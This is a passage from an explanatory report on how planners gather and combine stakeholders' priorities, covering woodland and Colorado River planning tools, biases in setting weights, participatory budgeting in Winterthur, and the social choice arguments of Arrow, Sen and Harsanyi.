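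The new search found a wider range of results than the conventional one on four measures, including investment cost and campus space. It isn't clear that stakeholders' objectives caused the improvement. All four measures depend on how much capacity the university builds, and the conventional search varied only how much energy each technology produced. A fairer comparison would vary capacity in both searches.

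### Woodland plans that meet a target

Planners can also show every plan that is good enough instead of searching for the one with the best score. ADD-TREES, a project at the University of Exeter and University College London, set out to do this for tree planting in Britain. In *Why ADD-TREES?*, Danny Williamson, the statistician who leads the project, writes that optimisation "can only be right if you have the true objective function", which no tool will ever have. He would rather find all the decisions that meet certain targets, such as net zero, and let the decision-maker choose among them.

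Some simulations of trees and soil need years of supercomputer time, which is too slow for checking so many decisions. The team replaces them with emulators, statistical models that learn to approximate a simulation from a limited number of runs. The team wants to test planting on individual fields because a species that stores carbon well in one place may die of heat and drought in another.

A list of every acceptable plan is useless if nobody can navigate it. With a hundred fields to plant or leave, about 10<sup>24</sup> plans would remain even if only one in a million met the targets. Williamson names navigation as one of the two main unsolved tasks. The targets also contain value judgments, because a plan that just misses the carbon target is excluded however good it is for wildlife.

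NetZeroPlus (2024), the research programme that includes ADD-TREES, describes a workshop where people from the environment department, the British Army, Network Rail and other bodies tried prototypes of the tools. Participants liked being able to compare several feasible scenarios and called one app intuitive and flexible. This account comes from the project itself, and the participants were its partners. The project's summary, NetZeroPlus' *ADD-TREES*, lists news up to 2025 but reports no planting decision or policy based on the tools.

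### Exploring rules for the Colorado River

A tool in the western United States was more directly connected to a government decision. About 40 million people rely on the Colorado River, and the rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, built a website where anyone could design replacement rules and test them in the agency's river model.

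The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* describes a program that let users choose how much water Lake Powell should release and when deliveries from Lake Mead should fall. The program then simulated each user's rule under more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions, without assigning probabilities to them. Users looked for robust rules, which perform acceptably in a wide range of futures, and decided for themselves what was acceptable. One person might check how often Lake Powell stays high enough to generate electricity, while another checks how often farms receive their full supply.

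All the strategies were anonymous, even to the agency. *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (Smith and Bonham, 2025) reports that, to protect users' anonymity, the developers mixed in strategies from an optimiser run with several sets of objectives. This anonymity could have helped with a problem from the herring workshops, where people were reluctant to reveal their preferences in front of opponents. But it also prevents anyone from telling whose interests the strategies represent, or whether one group entered dozens of them.

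The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the official environmental study, reports that users entered more than 500 strategies into the tool between December 2023 and March 2026. The Bureau used insights from these strategies to develop its options but did not treat the strategies as formal input. Smith and Bonham say non-profit groups and two federal wildlife and parks agencies used the tool to prepare formal submissions. The Bureau confirms that a proposal from seven environmental organisations became one of the five options in the draft study. It is not clear from either source how much of that proposal came from the tool, and the Bureau spent many months refining the proposal with the organisations.

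The tool did not lead to an agreement among the seven states that share the river. In August 2026 the Secretary of the Interior adopted a ten-year framework that leaves the specific cuts in water deliveries to later guidelines. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) attributes this to the states' failure to agree. The Secretary signed the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 on the same day as the framework, according to the department's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

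The two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963, and nobody knows how the talks would have gone without the tool, so it would be unfair to conclude that it failed. But it had an important gap. People could use it to explore how much water to hold back, but its model did not show how a shortage would be divided among water users, as Smith and Bonham note. When the Secretary adopted the framework, Arizona, California and Nevada were still negotiating over the size and distribution of future shortages.

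### What the analyst still decides

Choosing the slack is a value judgment because the slack caps how much extra people may spend on everything the cost formula leaves out. Bergup and colleagues stopped at 30 per cent, citing research that people generally accept up to that much, so no stakeholder could choose a campus plan that cost 31 per cent extra. The amount of money a percentage allows also depends on what the total includes. In the wind example, 2 per cent of £500 million is £10 million. If the analyst adds £500 million of existing grid costs that are the same in every plan, 2 per cent becomes £20 million, and twice as much wind power can move offshore.

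People can express only the disagreements that the sliders allow. Some Longyearbyen residents wanted to bring back coal, build nuclear power or use less energy, but the interface offered none of these. The researchers had excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because a reactor would be too large for the town. Neither reason rules out using less energy, and Vågerö and colleagues think that option would be worth adding, provided that the screen also showed how it would affect people's lives.

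Weights can also be built into the measures people use to compare plans. The Longyearbyen vulnerability score gave 50 per cent of the weight to dependence on imports, 20 per cent to dependence on the weather, 20 per cent to a lack of stored heat and 10 per cent to complexity. The researchers chose these weights according to their own view of what matters most. Other things being equal, a town running entirely on imported fuel scores 0.3 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one running entirely on wind and sun. If the first two weights were swapped, it would score 0.3 better. Nearly half the residents said they had prioritised vulnerability, which means that many of them were using the researchers' weights without having seen them.

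Simpler measures can hide choices too. The measure of visual impact counted only wind turbines, so a field of solar panels scored zero. The measure of emissions counted only diesel burned in the town, so imported ammonia counted as emission-free however it was made. Interviewing people about the measures first, as in Bochum, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Several stakeholders there considered technical reliability important, but the researchers left it out because their model didn't cover it.

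Someone also has to choose which design people see first. Every Longyearbyen resident started from the same arbitrary design, and earlier research on a similar tool found that the starting design can influence the one people submit. Vågerö and colleagues suggest giving each person a different random starting design in future. That would prevent one design from influencing everyone in the same direction and let researchers measure how strong the influence is.

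## What happens when stakeholders and citizens are asked for their priorities?

If an authority lets fifty people browse plans, they may each prefer a different one, and the authority still has to choose. Planners therefore often ask people for weights, or for choices from which analysts can infer the weights. The answers depend on how planners ask, who takes part and why. In the herring workshops, for example, some people exaggerated their preferences because they knew the answers would shape policy.

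### Two ways to ask for weights

The analytic hierarchy process uses pairwise comparison. A person considers two objectives at a time and says which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a resident of the bay says that seagrass is twice as important as fishing income, that income is three times as important as tourism, and that seagrass is four times as important as tourism. These answers don't quite fit together, because the first two imply that seagrass is six times as important as tourism. The software finds a compromise. With three objectives, it can multiply the ratios in each row, take the cube root and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent:

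| | Against seagrass | Against income | Against tourism | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagrass | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Income | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Tourism | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Each question is simple, but four objectives need six comparisons and ten need 45. The scale also limits how much weight one objective can get. If one objective is rated the maximum of 9 against every other, and the others are rated equal, it gets 75 per cent of the weight when there are four objectives but only 50 per cent when there are ten.

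A more serious weakness is that these comparisons typically leave out how much the plans differ on each objective (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*). The resident has said that seagrass matters more than income without knowing whether the choice involves one hectare or a hundred.

Swing weighting includes those amounts in the question. The resident imagines a bay with no fishing income and no protected seagrass, then chooses whether to first raise income to £1 million a year or protect 100 hectares of seagrass. Suppose the resident chooses seagrass, which gets 100 points, and gives the income increase 60. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 62.5 per cent for seagrass and 37.5 per cent for income.

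These points also imply that the resident would give up about £16,700 of income a year for a hectare of seagrass, since a hectare is worth 1 point and £1,000 of income is worth 0.06 points. At that price, the best plan is to close North and South. An analyst can tell the resident this price, and the resident may find it absurd and change the points.

### How the question changes the answer

People often neglect attribute ranges when they set weights. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) measured this tendency on an index where 1 means weights adjust fully to a change in range and 0 means they don't adjust at all. The results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

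Making only about a third of the needed adjustment to a weight can distort a decision badly. Suppose a new plan widens the gap between the cheapest and most expensive options from €100,000 to €500,000. For each euro to count the same as before, the weight on cost should become five times as large relative to the other weights. Someone who makes only a third of that adjustment raises it to about 2.3 times its original size. Each euro then counts for less than half as much as before, although the person's view of money hasn't changed.

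Similar answers turn up in real decisions. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind farm case in which one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. In another case, the most expensive option ranked first after economic objectives were given a low weight, which surprised two stakeholders. The stakeholder in the wind farm case may have cared that much about acceptance, but an official would want to confirm it before spending €117 million.

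The weights people give also depend on how the objectives are divided. When an analyst splits one objective into two, the two parts together tend to receive more weight than the original did, an effect called the splitting bias. Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on it, all of which reported a difference. They also report that average weights across large groups tend towards equality, or one divided by the number of objectives. With equal weights, "environment" would get a third of the weight on a list with cost and jobs, and replacing it with "water" and "wildlife" would raise the environment's share to half.

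*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. It develops a model to correct for this and applies it to weights from employees of an electric utility. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) objects to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, because averaging itself pulls weights towards equality. If one person weights cost and wildlife at 90 and 10 per cent and another at 10 and 90, the average is 50 each, though neither person's weights were close to equal.

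Warning people about the splitting bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training on local residents and university students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even though the participants were told to avoid it.

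Planners often ask about broad headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. This can produce the opposite distortion. Suppose someone cares equally about seven objectives, two economic and five environmental. The environmental heading should then get five-sevenths of the weight, or 71 per cent. But many people would find it more natural to give the two headings 50 per cent each, which gives each economic objective 25 per cent and each environmental one only 10.

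### What 61 real cases show

Most of these experiments used students and invented decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. Stakeholders supplied the weights in 33 of the cases and experts in 17.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Average weight on environmental and on economic objectives | 38% and 22% |
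| Average weight on social and on economic objectives | 29% and 21% |
| Average highest weight, on lists of up to 5 objectives and of more than 15 | 40% and 18% |
| Share of objectives with a weight of 5% or less, on the same two kinds of list | 3% and 71% |
| Sets in which objectives under the shortest heading averaged more weight than those under the longest | 71% |
| Sets in which the main headings had nearly equal weights | 5% |

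The second-last row is consistent with the distortion from uneven headings. In about a third of the sets, the two headings received roughly the same total weight even though one had more objectives under it. The last row is evidence against the idea that people simply weight everything equally. But nobody assigned these lists at random, and an analyst may have given one objective its own heading because everyone already agreed that it mattered most. The participants' true priorities are also unknown, so this kind of comparison can't prove that a particular weight is wrong.

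The same caution applies to the low weight given to economic objectives. Range neglect or a reluctance to put money above nature in front of an interviewer could explain it. Marttunen and colleagues also suggest simpler reasons: many of the people invited represented environmental or social interests, few would have had to pay for the project, and in some cases the plans' costs differed little.

An organised group can also exploit the list of objectives. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues write in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that lists grow partly because stakeholders want objectives likely to favour the plan they prefer, and analysts are reluctant to refuse them. If everyone weights the whole list at once, a group that gets "wildlife" replaced by "birds", "fish" and "insects" may increase the total weight given to nature without persuading anyone that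 it matters more. Merging objectives can have the reverse effect, so an official who tidies up a list may also change the weights.

An analyst can check for these effects by asking half the participants about the short list and the other half about the long one. If the two halves favour different plans, the layout is influencing the decision. This requires more interviews, and with ten participants it would reveal only very large effects.

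### Eleven people and a river basin

Researchers combined browsing with pairwise comparison in the Lossa River Basin, a farming area of about 14,000 hectares in central Germany. They divided the basin into 243 patches and used an evolutionary search to choose one of four kinds of land management for each patch. The four objectives were bird habitat, river flow in dry periods, low nitrate pollution and farm income after production costs. The search found 2,419 plans for which no other plan was better on one objective without being worse on another.

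In early 2019, researchers interviewed 11 local experts: four from nature conservation, three from farming, two from water management, one forester and one landscape planner. Each plan appeared on a screen as a line crossing four vertical axes, one for each objective, with a higher crossing meaning a better result. The participants explored the plans, then made six pairwise comparisons and saw the resulting weights. The researchers averaged the weights and used them in a weighted sum to pick one of the 2,419 plans.

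Averaged over all 11 people, low nitrate pollution had 43 per cent of the weight, bird habitat 27, river flow 16 and farm income 14. The conservationists gave farm income 9 per cent and the farmers gave it 34. Different sets of weights led to three plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose weights lead to it | All 11 people; also the conservation, water and forestry groups | The farmers; also the landscape planner, who weighted everything equally | The five professional groups, counted equally |
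| Farm income | −39% | −13% | −28% |
| Nitrate leaving the basin | −24% | −10% | −19% |
| Bird habitat | +29% | +25% | +29% |
| River flow in dry periods | +1.8% | +2.7% | +2.0% |

Plans A and C come from the same interviews, but A counts each interviewee equally and C counts each profession equally. Plan C leaves farmers about €387,000 a year better off. Neither method reflects how many people in the basin farm, fish or drink the water. If the researchers had interviewed a fourth farmer instead of a fourth conservationist, the average would have moved towards farm income.

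The farmers' own plan still cuts farm income by 13 per cent, though the income figures leave out subsidies for environmentally friendly farming. The farmers told the interviewers that they would accept lower yields in return for compensation. That condition can't be written as a weight, so a planner who read only the numbers would miss an offer that might have settled much of the dispute.

Participants never saw the plan that their weights selected. The researchers assumed that people who had studied the trade-offs could foresee the result, but now recommend showing it to them. One reason to do so is that residents of Longyearbyen chose energy systems with a median extra cost six times what they had said they would accept. The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing how much each outcome varies between the plans. Participants gave river flow more weight than farm income, although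 river flow differs by less than one percentage point between the three plans and farm income differs by 26 points.

There were only 11 interviews because each took up to two hours. The work ended with the three plans, and the proposed next step was a workshop where stakeholders could accept a plan or revise the weights. The study therefore shows how to find a plan that fits people's answers, but not whether farmers or officials would carry it out.

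### Ranges instead of one average

Multicriteria mapping asks for less precision and records more of the disagreement. In an interview, each participant gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on every criterion, explains the scores, and then weights the criteria. Suppose a fisher in the bay gives income 60 per cent of the weight and seagrass 40, and scores two plans from 0 to 100:

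| Plan | Income score | Seagrass score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close North | 70 to 80 | 20 to 60 | 50 to 72 |
| Close South | 30 to 50 | 70 to 90 | 46 to 66 |

The fisher prefers closing North on both the pessimistic and the optimistic totals, but the ranges overlap. Closing South would be better if seagrass in North recovered poorly and boats shut out of South found other work. Unlike a single score, the interview notes would show that the wide range for seagrass in North comes from doubt about recovery, which a survey by divers might reduce.

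Participants can also set a threshold that excludes an option from their own appraisal. Someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy the last seagrass in the bay can rule out every plan that would do so, without having to make up a price for the seagrass.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain that analysts usually summarise the method's results as the average pessimistic and average optimistic score for each stakeholder group and for the whole sample, alongside the range of weights. These averages can hide disagreement. If one person scores a plan from 10 to 20 and another from 80 to 90, the averages run from 45 to 55, a range that matches neither person's view. An official should therefore read the individual appraisals before the summary.

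Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call the method resource-intensive, which is the main practical objection to it, and hard to repeat across countries and over time. The method also leaves the choice to the official. This keeps the disagreement visible, but it makes any influence of the appraisals hard to trace, because an official who has read twenty of them can find support for several plans.

### Policies within a budget

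Participatory value evaluation is an online method that can reach far more people. It asks them which policies they would choose if they were a government with a limited budget. Suppose a town has £10 million and is considering a flood wall (£6 million), a bus route (£5 million) and home insulation (£4 million). It can't afford both the wall and the bus route, but it can afford either one with insulation. A resident who picks the bus route and insulation has therefore chosen the bus route over the wall. Analysts can use many such choices to estimate how people value each policy's effects, without asking anyone to state a weight.

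The Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used the method in 2020 to consult residents on energy policy. It asked them to assess six broad directions:

- The municipality takes the lead and acts on what residents consider important.
- Residents generate their own energy.
- The market decides, and companies must involve residents.
- Large wind and solar parks go in a small number of places.
- The municipality specialises in storage and becomes the battery of the Netherlands.
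- The municipality becomes a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country.

Participants also gave reasons for their assessments. Researchers identified five values in these reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They then estimated how each person ranked the values and which values that person connected with each option.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, used these estimates for 876 participants to look for several agreements instead of one. In their simulation, each participant starts with their own weights. At every step, the weights move a little towards those of similar participants but are also pulled back towards their original values. Two participants stay linked only while the difference between them is within both their tolerances. When the weights stop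 changing, each connected group shares one set of weights.

The formula for a person's dissatisfaction with a group's weights adds up one term for each value:

((group's weight − own weight) ÷ (1 − own weight))<sup>2</sup>

The program assigns a penalty of 0.063 for moving a weight by 0.1 if the person's own weight was 0.6, but only 0.016 if it was 0.2. It therefore treats people as less willing to compromise on the value they care about most, by a factor of about four in this example.

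The strictest tolerance setting gave 45 groups, the next two gave 8 and 3, and the loosest put everyone in one group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the eight-group result. A single average ranking would have concealed how differently these eight groups ranked the energy options. Every option came first or joint first for at least one group and last or joint last for another. Supplying the whole country, for example, was the top choice of one group and the bottom choice of another.

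The rankings don't show how many people hold each one, however. At the strictest setting, the program produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. If the eight groups are similarly uneven, one ranking might represent 700 people and an opposing one only seven. The researchers also set the tolerance themselves, based on how far apart the participants were, and applied it to everyone without asking residents how much they would concede. Using more groups improves the fit partly automatically, since 876 groups of one would fit perfectly.

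Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas if the groups live in different places. That could work for local wind parks, but it is harder for decisions such as whether the municipality should lead or leave matters to the market. They also mention targeted marketing and election campaigns as uses. Residents who answered a consultation to influence energy policy might object to those uses.

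The 2026 analysis came too late to guide the consultation it draws on, and it tests a method of grouping people, not the effect of their answers on policy. A municipality can make a consultation's effect on policy easier to check by announcing beforehand what it will do with the results, such as publicly explaining any decision to reject the most popular option.

### A committee that spends the money

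In the Swiss city of Winterthur, a committee of residents decides how to spend about 400,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year from a foundation for art, culture and history on local cultural projects. In 2024, members voted on half the money and allocated the other half through group discussion. Some were unsure whether to support what they liked or what would be good for the city. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a redesign of the process that asks members about both.

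The committee of 38 first agreed on eight aims, such as arousing curiosity and supporting newcomers, and each member distributed points among them. Curiosity received the most, 19 per cent, and tradition the least, 6 per cent. Members also voted on how much of the budget should follow these shared aims rather than personal votes. The shares they proposed for the aims ranged from 20 to 80 per cent but averaged 49.5, so they settled on half.

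Thirty-six members attended the decision day in March 2025. In the morning, groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and gave the projects points. In the afternoon, each member spread 20 points over at least three projects. The program then gave every person and every aim a virtual account. Each person had a little over CHF 5,000, the curiosity group had about CHF 36,000 and the tradition group about CHF 11,000. A project could receive money only if its supporters' accounts could cover its cost. The program repeatedly funded the affordable project with the strongest support and charged its supporters in proportion to the support they had given.

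Dividing the budget into individual accounts can change which projects are funded. For example, ten people have CHF 10,000 to allocate. Six want two concerts at CHF 5,000 each, and the other four want a reading club at CHF 3,000. If the projects with the most votes win, the concerts use the whole budget. If each person instead has an account with CHF 1,000, the six can pay for only one concert, and the four can pay for their club. The remaining CHF 2,000 stays unspent unless the organisers add a rule for leftovers.

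In Winterthur, the program funded 43 of 121 proposals for a total of CHF 378,901. Yang and Scheurer compare this with funding the highest-scoring projects until the money runs out:

| Method | Projects funded | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal votes only, highest scores first | 35 | CHF 10,855 |
| Group points only, highest scores first | 33 | CHF 11,476 |
| Both, with virtual accounts | 43 | CHF 8,812 |

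The accounts probably explain most of the shift to smaller projects, because a project's cost had no detectable effect on how people voted. A test that combined both kinds of points but still funded the highest scores first would show whether this is right. Yang and Scheurer also report that the chosen projects scored higher in total on the committee's aims, with 86 points against 71 and 68.5. The average was about 2 points per project under all three methods, so the total was higher because more projects were funded, not because they fit the aims better.

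### What the committee members thought

Of the 36 members who attended, 32 answered a survey. Twenty-two were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection, eight were rather satisfied and two were rather dissatisfied. Fifteen said the experience had changed how they saw culture or the city. One, a board member of a conservative party, was glad to work with younger people with different views.

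Members' understanding of the process was weaker than their satisfaction with it. Several wanted a better explanation of the software, and one found the final results hard to follow. Another said they didn't quite understand the method but thought it was good that "somehow everything was taken into account". Members saw the results at the end of a long day, which left little time to study the receipts showing who had paid for what. People can trust a rule they don't understand, but they would find it hard to notice a mistake.

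Ten members said the program had influenced how they voted. One no longer gave personal votes to favourite projects, and another ignored projects with no chance. Members saw the groups' points before voting individually, and broad support from other groups was the strongest predictor of a personal vote. The personal half of the budget therefore depended more on the group half than the equal split suggests. Where independence matters, Yang and Scheurer recommend hiding the group results until everyone has voted.

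The organisers draw names by lot, but usually only 10 to 15 per cent of those invited accept. About three in five members in 2025 had a university-level education, and the median age was 52. Each member received CHF 500, and extra money was available for people with care duties or lost earnings, which removes some obstacles to taking part. The survey is limited evidence because people who declined the invitation didn't answer it, and because both authors helped to design or run the process.

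The committee's choices took effect immediately because the foundation had agreed in advance to fund them. Yang and Scheurer caution that the approach may not transfer to higher-stakes decisions. Cultural grants are small and separate, so a committee can satisfy a minority by funding its project. A catch limit or a power line, however, gives everyone the same result.

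## Is there a correct way to combine conflicting priorities?

When everyone has to live with the same catch limit or power line, an authority that has collected people's priorities still needs a rule for turning them into one choice. Reasonable rules can disagree completely. Suppose three equally large groups with an interest in the bay score three plans from 0 to 10:

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
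|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Hoteliers | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Divers | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | **20** | 17 | 19 |
| Lowest score | 1 | **5** | 4 |
| Product | 90 | 180 | **200** |

Adding the scores selects P, which gives the divers almost nothing. Max-min, which picks the plan with the best score for the worst-off group, selects Q. Multiplying the scores selects R, which has a high total and no very low scores.

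Majority voting doesn't settle the matter, because each plan loses to one of the others. Fishers and hoteliers prefer P to Q, fishers and divers prefer Q to R, and hoteliers and divers prefer R to P. If the authority holds a vote between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the plan. Starting with P against Q leads to R, starting with Q against R leads to P, and starting with R against P leads to Q.

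### What Arrow proved

The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would avoid the trouble. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule or restriction that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any preferences | The rule works however people rank the plans | Voting only on questions where opinions line up along one scale |
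| A full ranking | The result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle | Majority votes on pairs of plans |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one plan to another, so does the collective ranking | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
| Independence | The collective order of two plans depends only on how people rank those two | Points for first, second and third place |
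| No dictator | Nobody's preferences prevail whatever the others want | Adopting one person's ranking |

Arrow proved that with three or more plans, no rule based on people's rankings can meet all five conditions.

Independence is the condition that ordinary voting methods most often break. Suppose each group gives 3 points to its favourite plan, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, a method known as the Borda count. P, Q and R tie on 6 points each. If the fishers now move Q from second place to last, R gets 7 points and P stays on 6. R has overtaken P, although no group has changed its mind about those two plans. (Min-max scaling has a similar fault, since adding an irrelevant plan can change the winner.)

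It is debatable whether this is a serious fault. The fishers' ranking of Q might be evidence of how strongly they prefer P to R, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written to justify the condition. The best practical defence of the condition is that rules that don't meet it give people an incentive to misreport their rankings.

Giving up the first condition is often more promising. Suppose three people favour catch limits of 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tonnes, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, such preferences can't produce a circle. The middle person's favourite, 5,000 tonnes, beats every other limit. P, Q and R can't be arranged along a scale like this, because each is some group's last choice.

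Discussion may help people's opinions line up along a single scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, evidence from organised public deliberations is consistent with this, though researchers need more. Discussion seems more likely to do this for the size of a quota than for whole plans that differ in income, wildlife and location at once.

### What the scores add

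The sum, max-min and the product can all meet Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, because they use information that rankings leave out. Each needs different information. A simple test is to change the divers' scale while leaving their order of preference alone:

| Rule | What it needs to know | Original scores | Divers' scores × 10 | Divers' scores + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | Rankings only | Circle | Circle | Circle |
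| Sum | How one group's gains compare with another's | P | Q | P |
| Max-min | Which group is worse off | Q | P | P |
| Product | What a score of zero means for each group | R | R | P |

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when we know how strongly each group feels on its own scale, if nobody can compare one group's scale with another's. Once such comparisons are possible, the circle can disappear. In a move from R to P, the fishers gain 5 points, while the hoteliers lose 1 and the divers lose 3. If each group's vote counts in proportion to what it has at stake, P wins by 5 to 4. P also beats Q, by 7 to 4, so this kind of voting picks the same option as adding up the points.

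Someone still has to justify treating a diver's point as equal to a fisher's. One option is to set each group's favourite plan to 1 and its least favourite to 0. In the example, P and R then tie at 1.75 each. But this scaling assumes that every group has the same amount to gain or lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection, that a person who is content with cheap food would count as no better off than one who is satisfied only by caviar.

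Another option is to compare things that outsiders can measure, such as income, health or travel time. This is easier to check and makes expensive tastes less of a problem. But it can miss what matters most to a group, and an official still has to decide how much a pound is worth to a poor household compared with a rich one.

Scores also give people a reason to exaggerate, as some did in the herring workshops. If the divers claimed that Q was worth 9 to them instead of 5, its total would rise to 21 and it would win. Ranking the plans doesn't remove the incentive. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner from rankings, and there are at least three possible winners, it either lets one person decide the winner every time or sometimes lets people get a result they prefer by giving a false ranking.

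Comparing the plans by their middle scores makes it harder to gain by exaggerating. P's middle score is 9, Q's is 6 and R's is 5, so P wins, and Q's middle score stays at 6 however much the divers exaggerate. But the divers' real dislike of P has no effect either, so P would win even if it bankrupted every diving business in the bay.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding together different people's welfare. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a formula whose form people could choose according to their own values. John Harsanyi defended the sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His best-known argument uses decisions under risk, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, reduces it to three assumptions:

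1. What is better for each person, when outcomes are uncertain, follows expected utility. A gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their chances.
2. What is better overall follows expected utility too.
3. A gamble that is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, is better overall. Two gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall value of a plan must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He used "utilities" in the technical sense introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived them from preferences among gambles. If the fishers' scores are utilities in this sense, the fishers are indifferent between getting Q for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of P and an 80 per cent chance of R, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

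A case with two groups shows why the assumptions exclude max-min and the product. Suppose two extreme plans give the groups utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a compromise gives them (4, 4). If the authority tosses a coin between the extremes, each group's expected utility is 5, so both prefer the coin toss to the compromise. The toss is therefore better overall, by the third assumption. Its value is the average of the two extremes' values, by the second assumption, so at least one extreme must also be better than the compromise. Max-min and the product both rank the compromise above either extreme, so anyone who uses them has to reject one of the assumptions.

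Many people would reject a coin toss that leaves one group with everything and the other with nothing, since both groups know beforehand that it will end this way. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third assumption. Other critics doubt that the overall ranking should follow expected utility.

People can also agree on a gamble for incompatible reasons. Suppose the fishers and divers both support a trial opening of a closed fishing ground, the fishers because they are sure the seagrass will survive, and the divers because they are sure it will die and lead to a permanent ban. At least one group is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that the trial is a good idea.

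### Sen's objection and the missing weights

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it justified adding up welfare. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, and Sen saw "no obligation" to use them in every discussion of individual or social welfare.

Suppose the three groups' scores measure well-being, but each group is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of its score. Harsanyi's theorem then supports adding up the square roots. With equal weights, P gets 7.2, Q gets 7.1 and R gets 7.4, so R ranks first even though P has the largest total well-being.

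Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical scale before decision theory supplied one. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make a vague idea precise, and his critics are arguing about the meaning of a word. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but does not accept that attempts to use it answer Sen's objection. If caution about risk changes the scores, it can change who gets their preferred plan, and someone has to decide whether it should, whichever definition a planner picks.

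Greaves does accept a different criticism, which matters more for planning tools, that the theorem supports a weighted sum without fixing the weights. A group's preferences among gambles determine its utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The divers' preferences, for example, don't show whether their scores should run from 1 to 5 or from 10 to 50.

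The choice of weights can decide which plan wins. If fishers and hoteliers each have a weight of 1, plan P wins when the weight for divers is below 1.33, plan R wins between 1.33 and 3, and plan Q wins above 3. An official could therefore accept Harsanyi's proof and still defend any of the three plans.

Harsanyi's second argument supports equal weights. He argued that an impartial observer should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, this observer would expect 6.7 from P, 5.7 from Q and 6.3 from R, and would choose P. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, so they would choose Q. Even if Harsanyi is right about how the observer should choose, someone still has to put the groups' utilities on one scale before averaging them.

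Some reasons for unequal weights have nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Whether money is taken from a rich person to help a poor one or the other way round, the recipient approves and the payer objects. An authority that wants to treat the two cases differently needs to know who is poor. Similarly, it needs more than preferences to take into account that the divers have a legal right to use the site, or that the fishers damaged it, if either is true.

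### Does the theorem apply to one planner with several criteria?

The table could describe one official's problem, with income, tourism and habitat in place of the fishers, hoteliers and divers. Arrow's theorem then seems to imply that no general method can combine the three criteria into an overall ranking. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, finds that philosophers of science and engineers have widely discussed this possibility.

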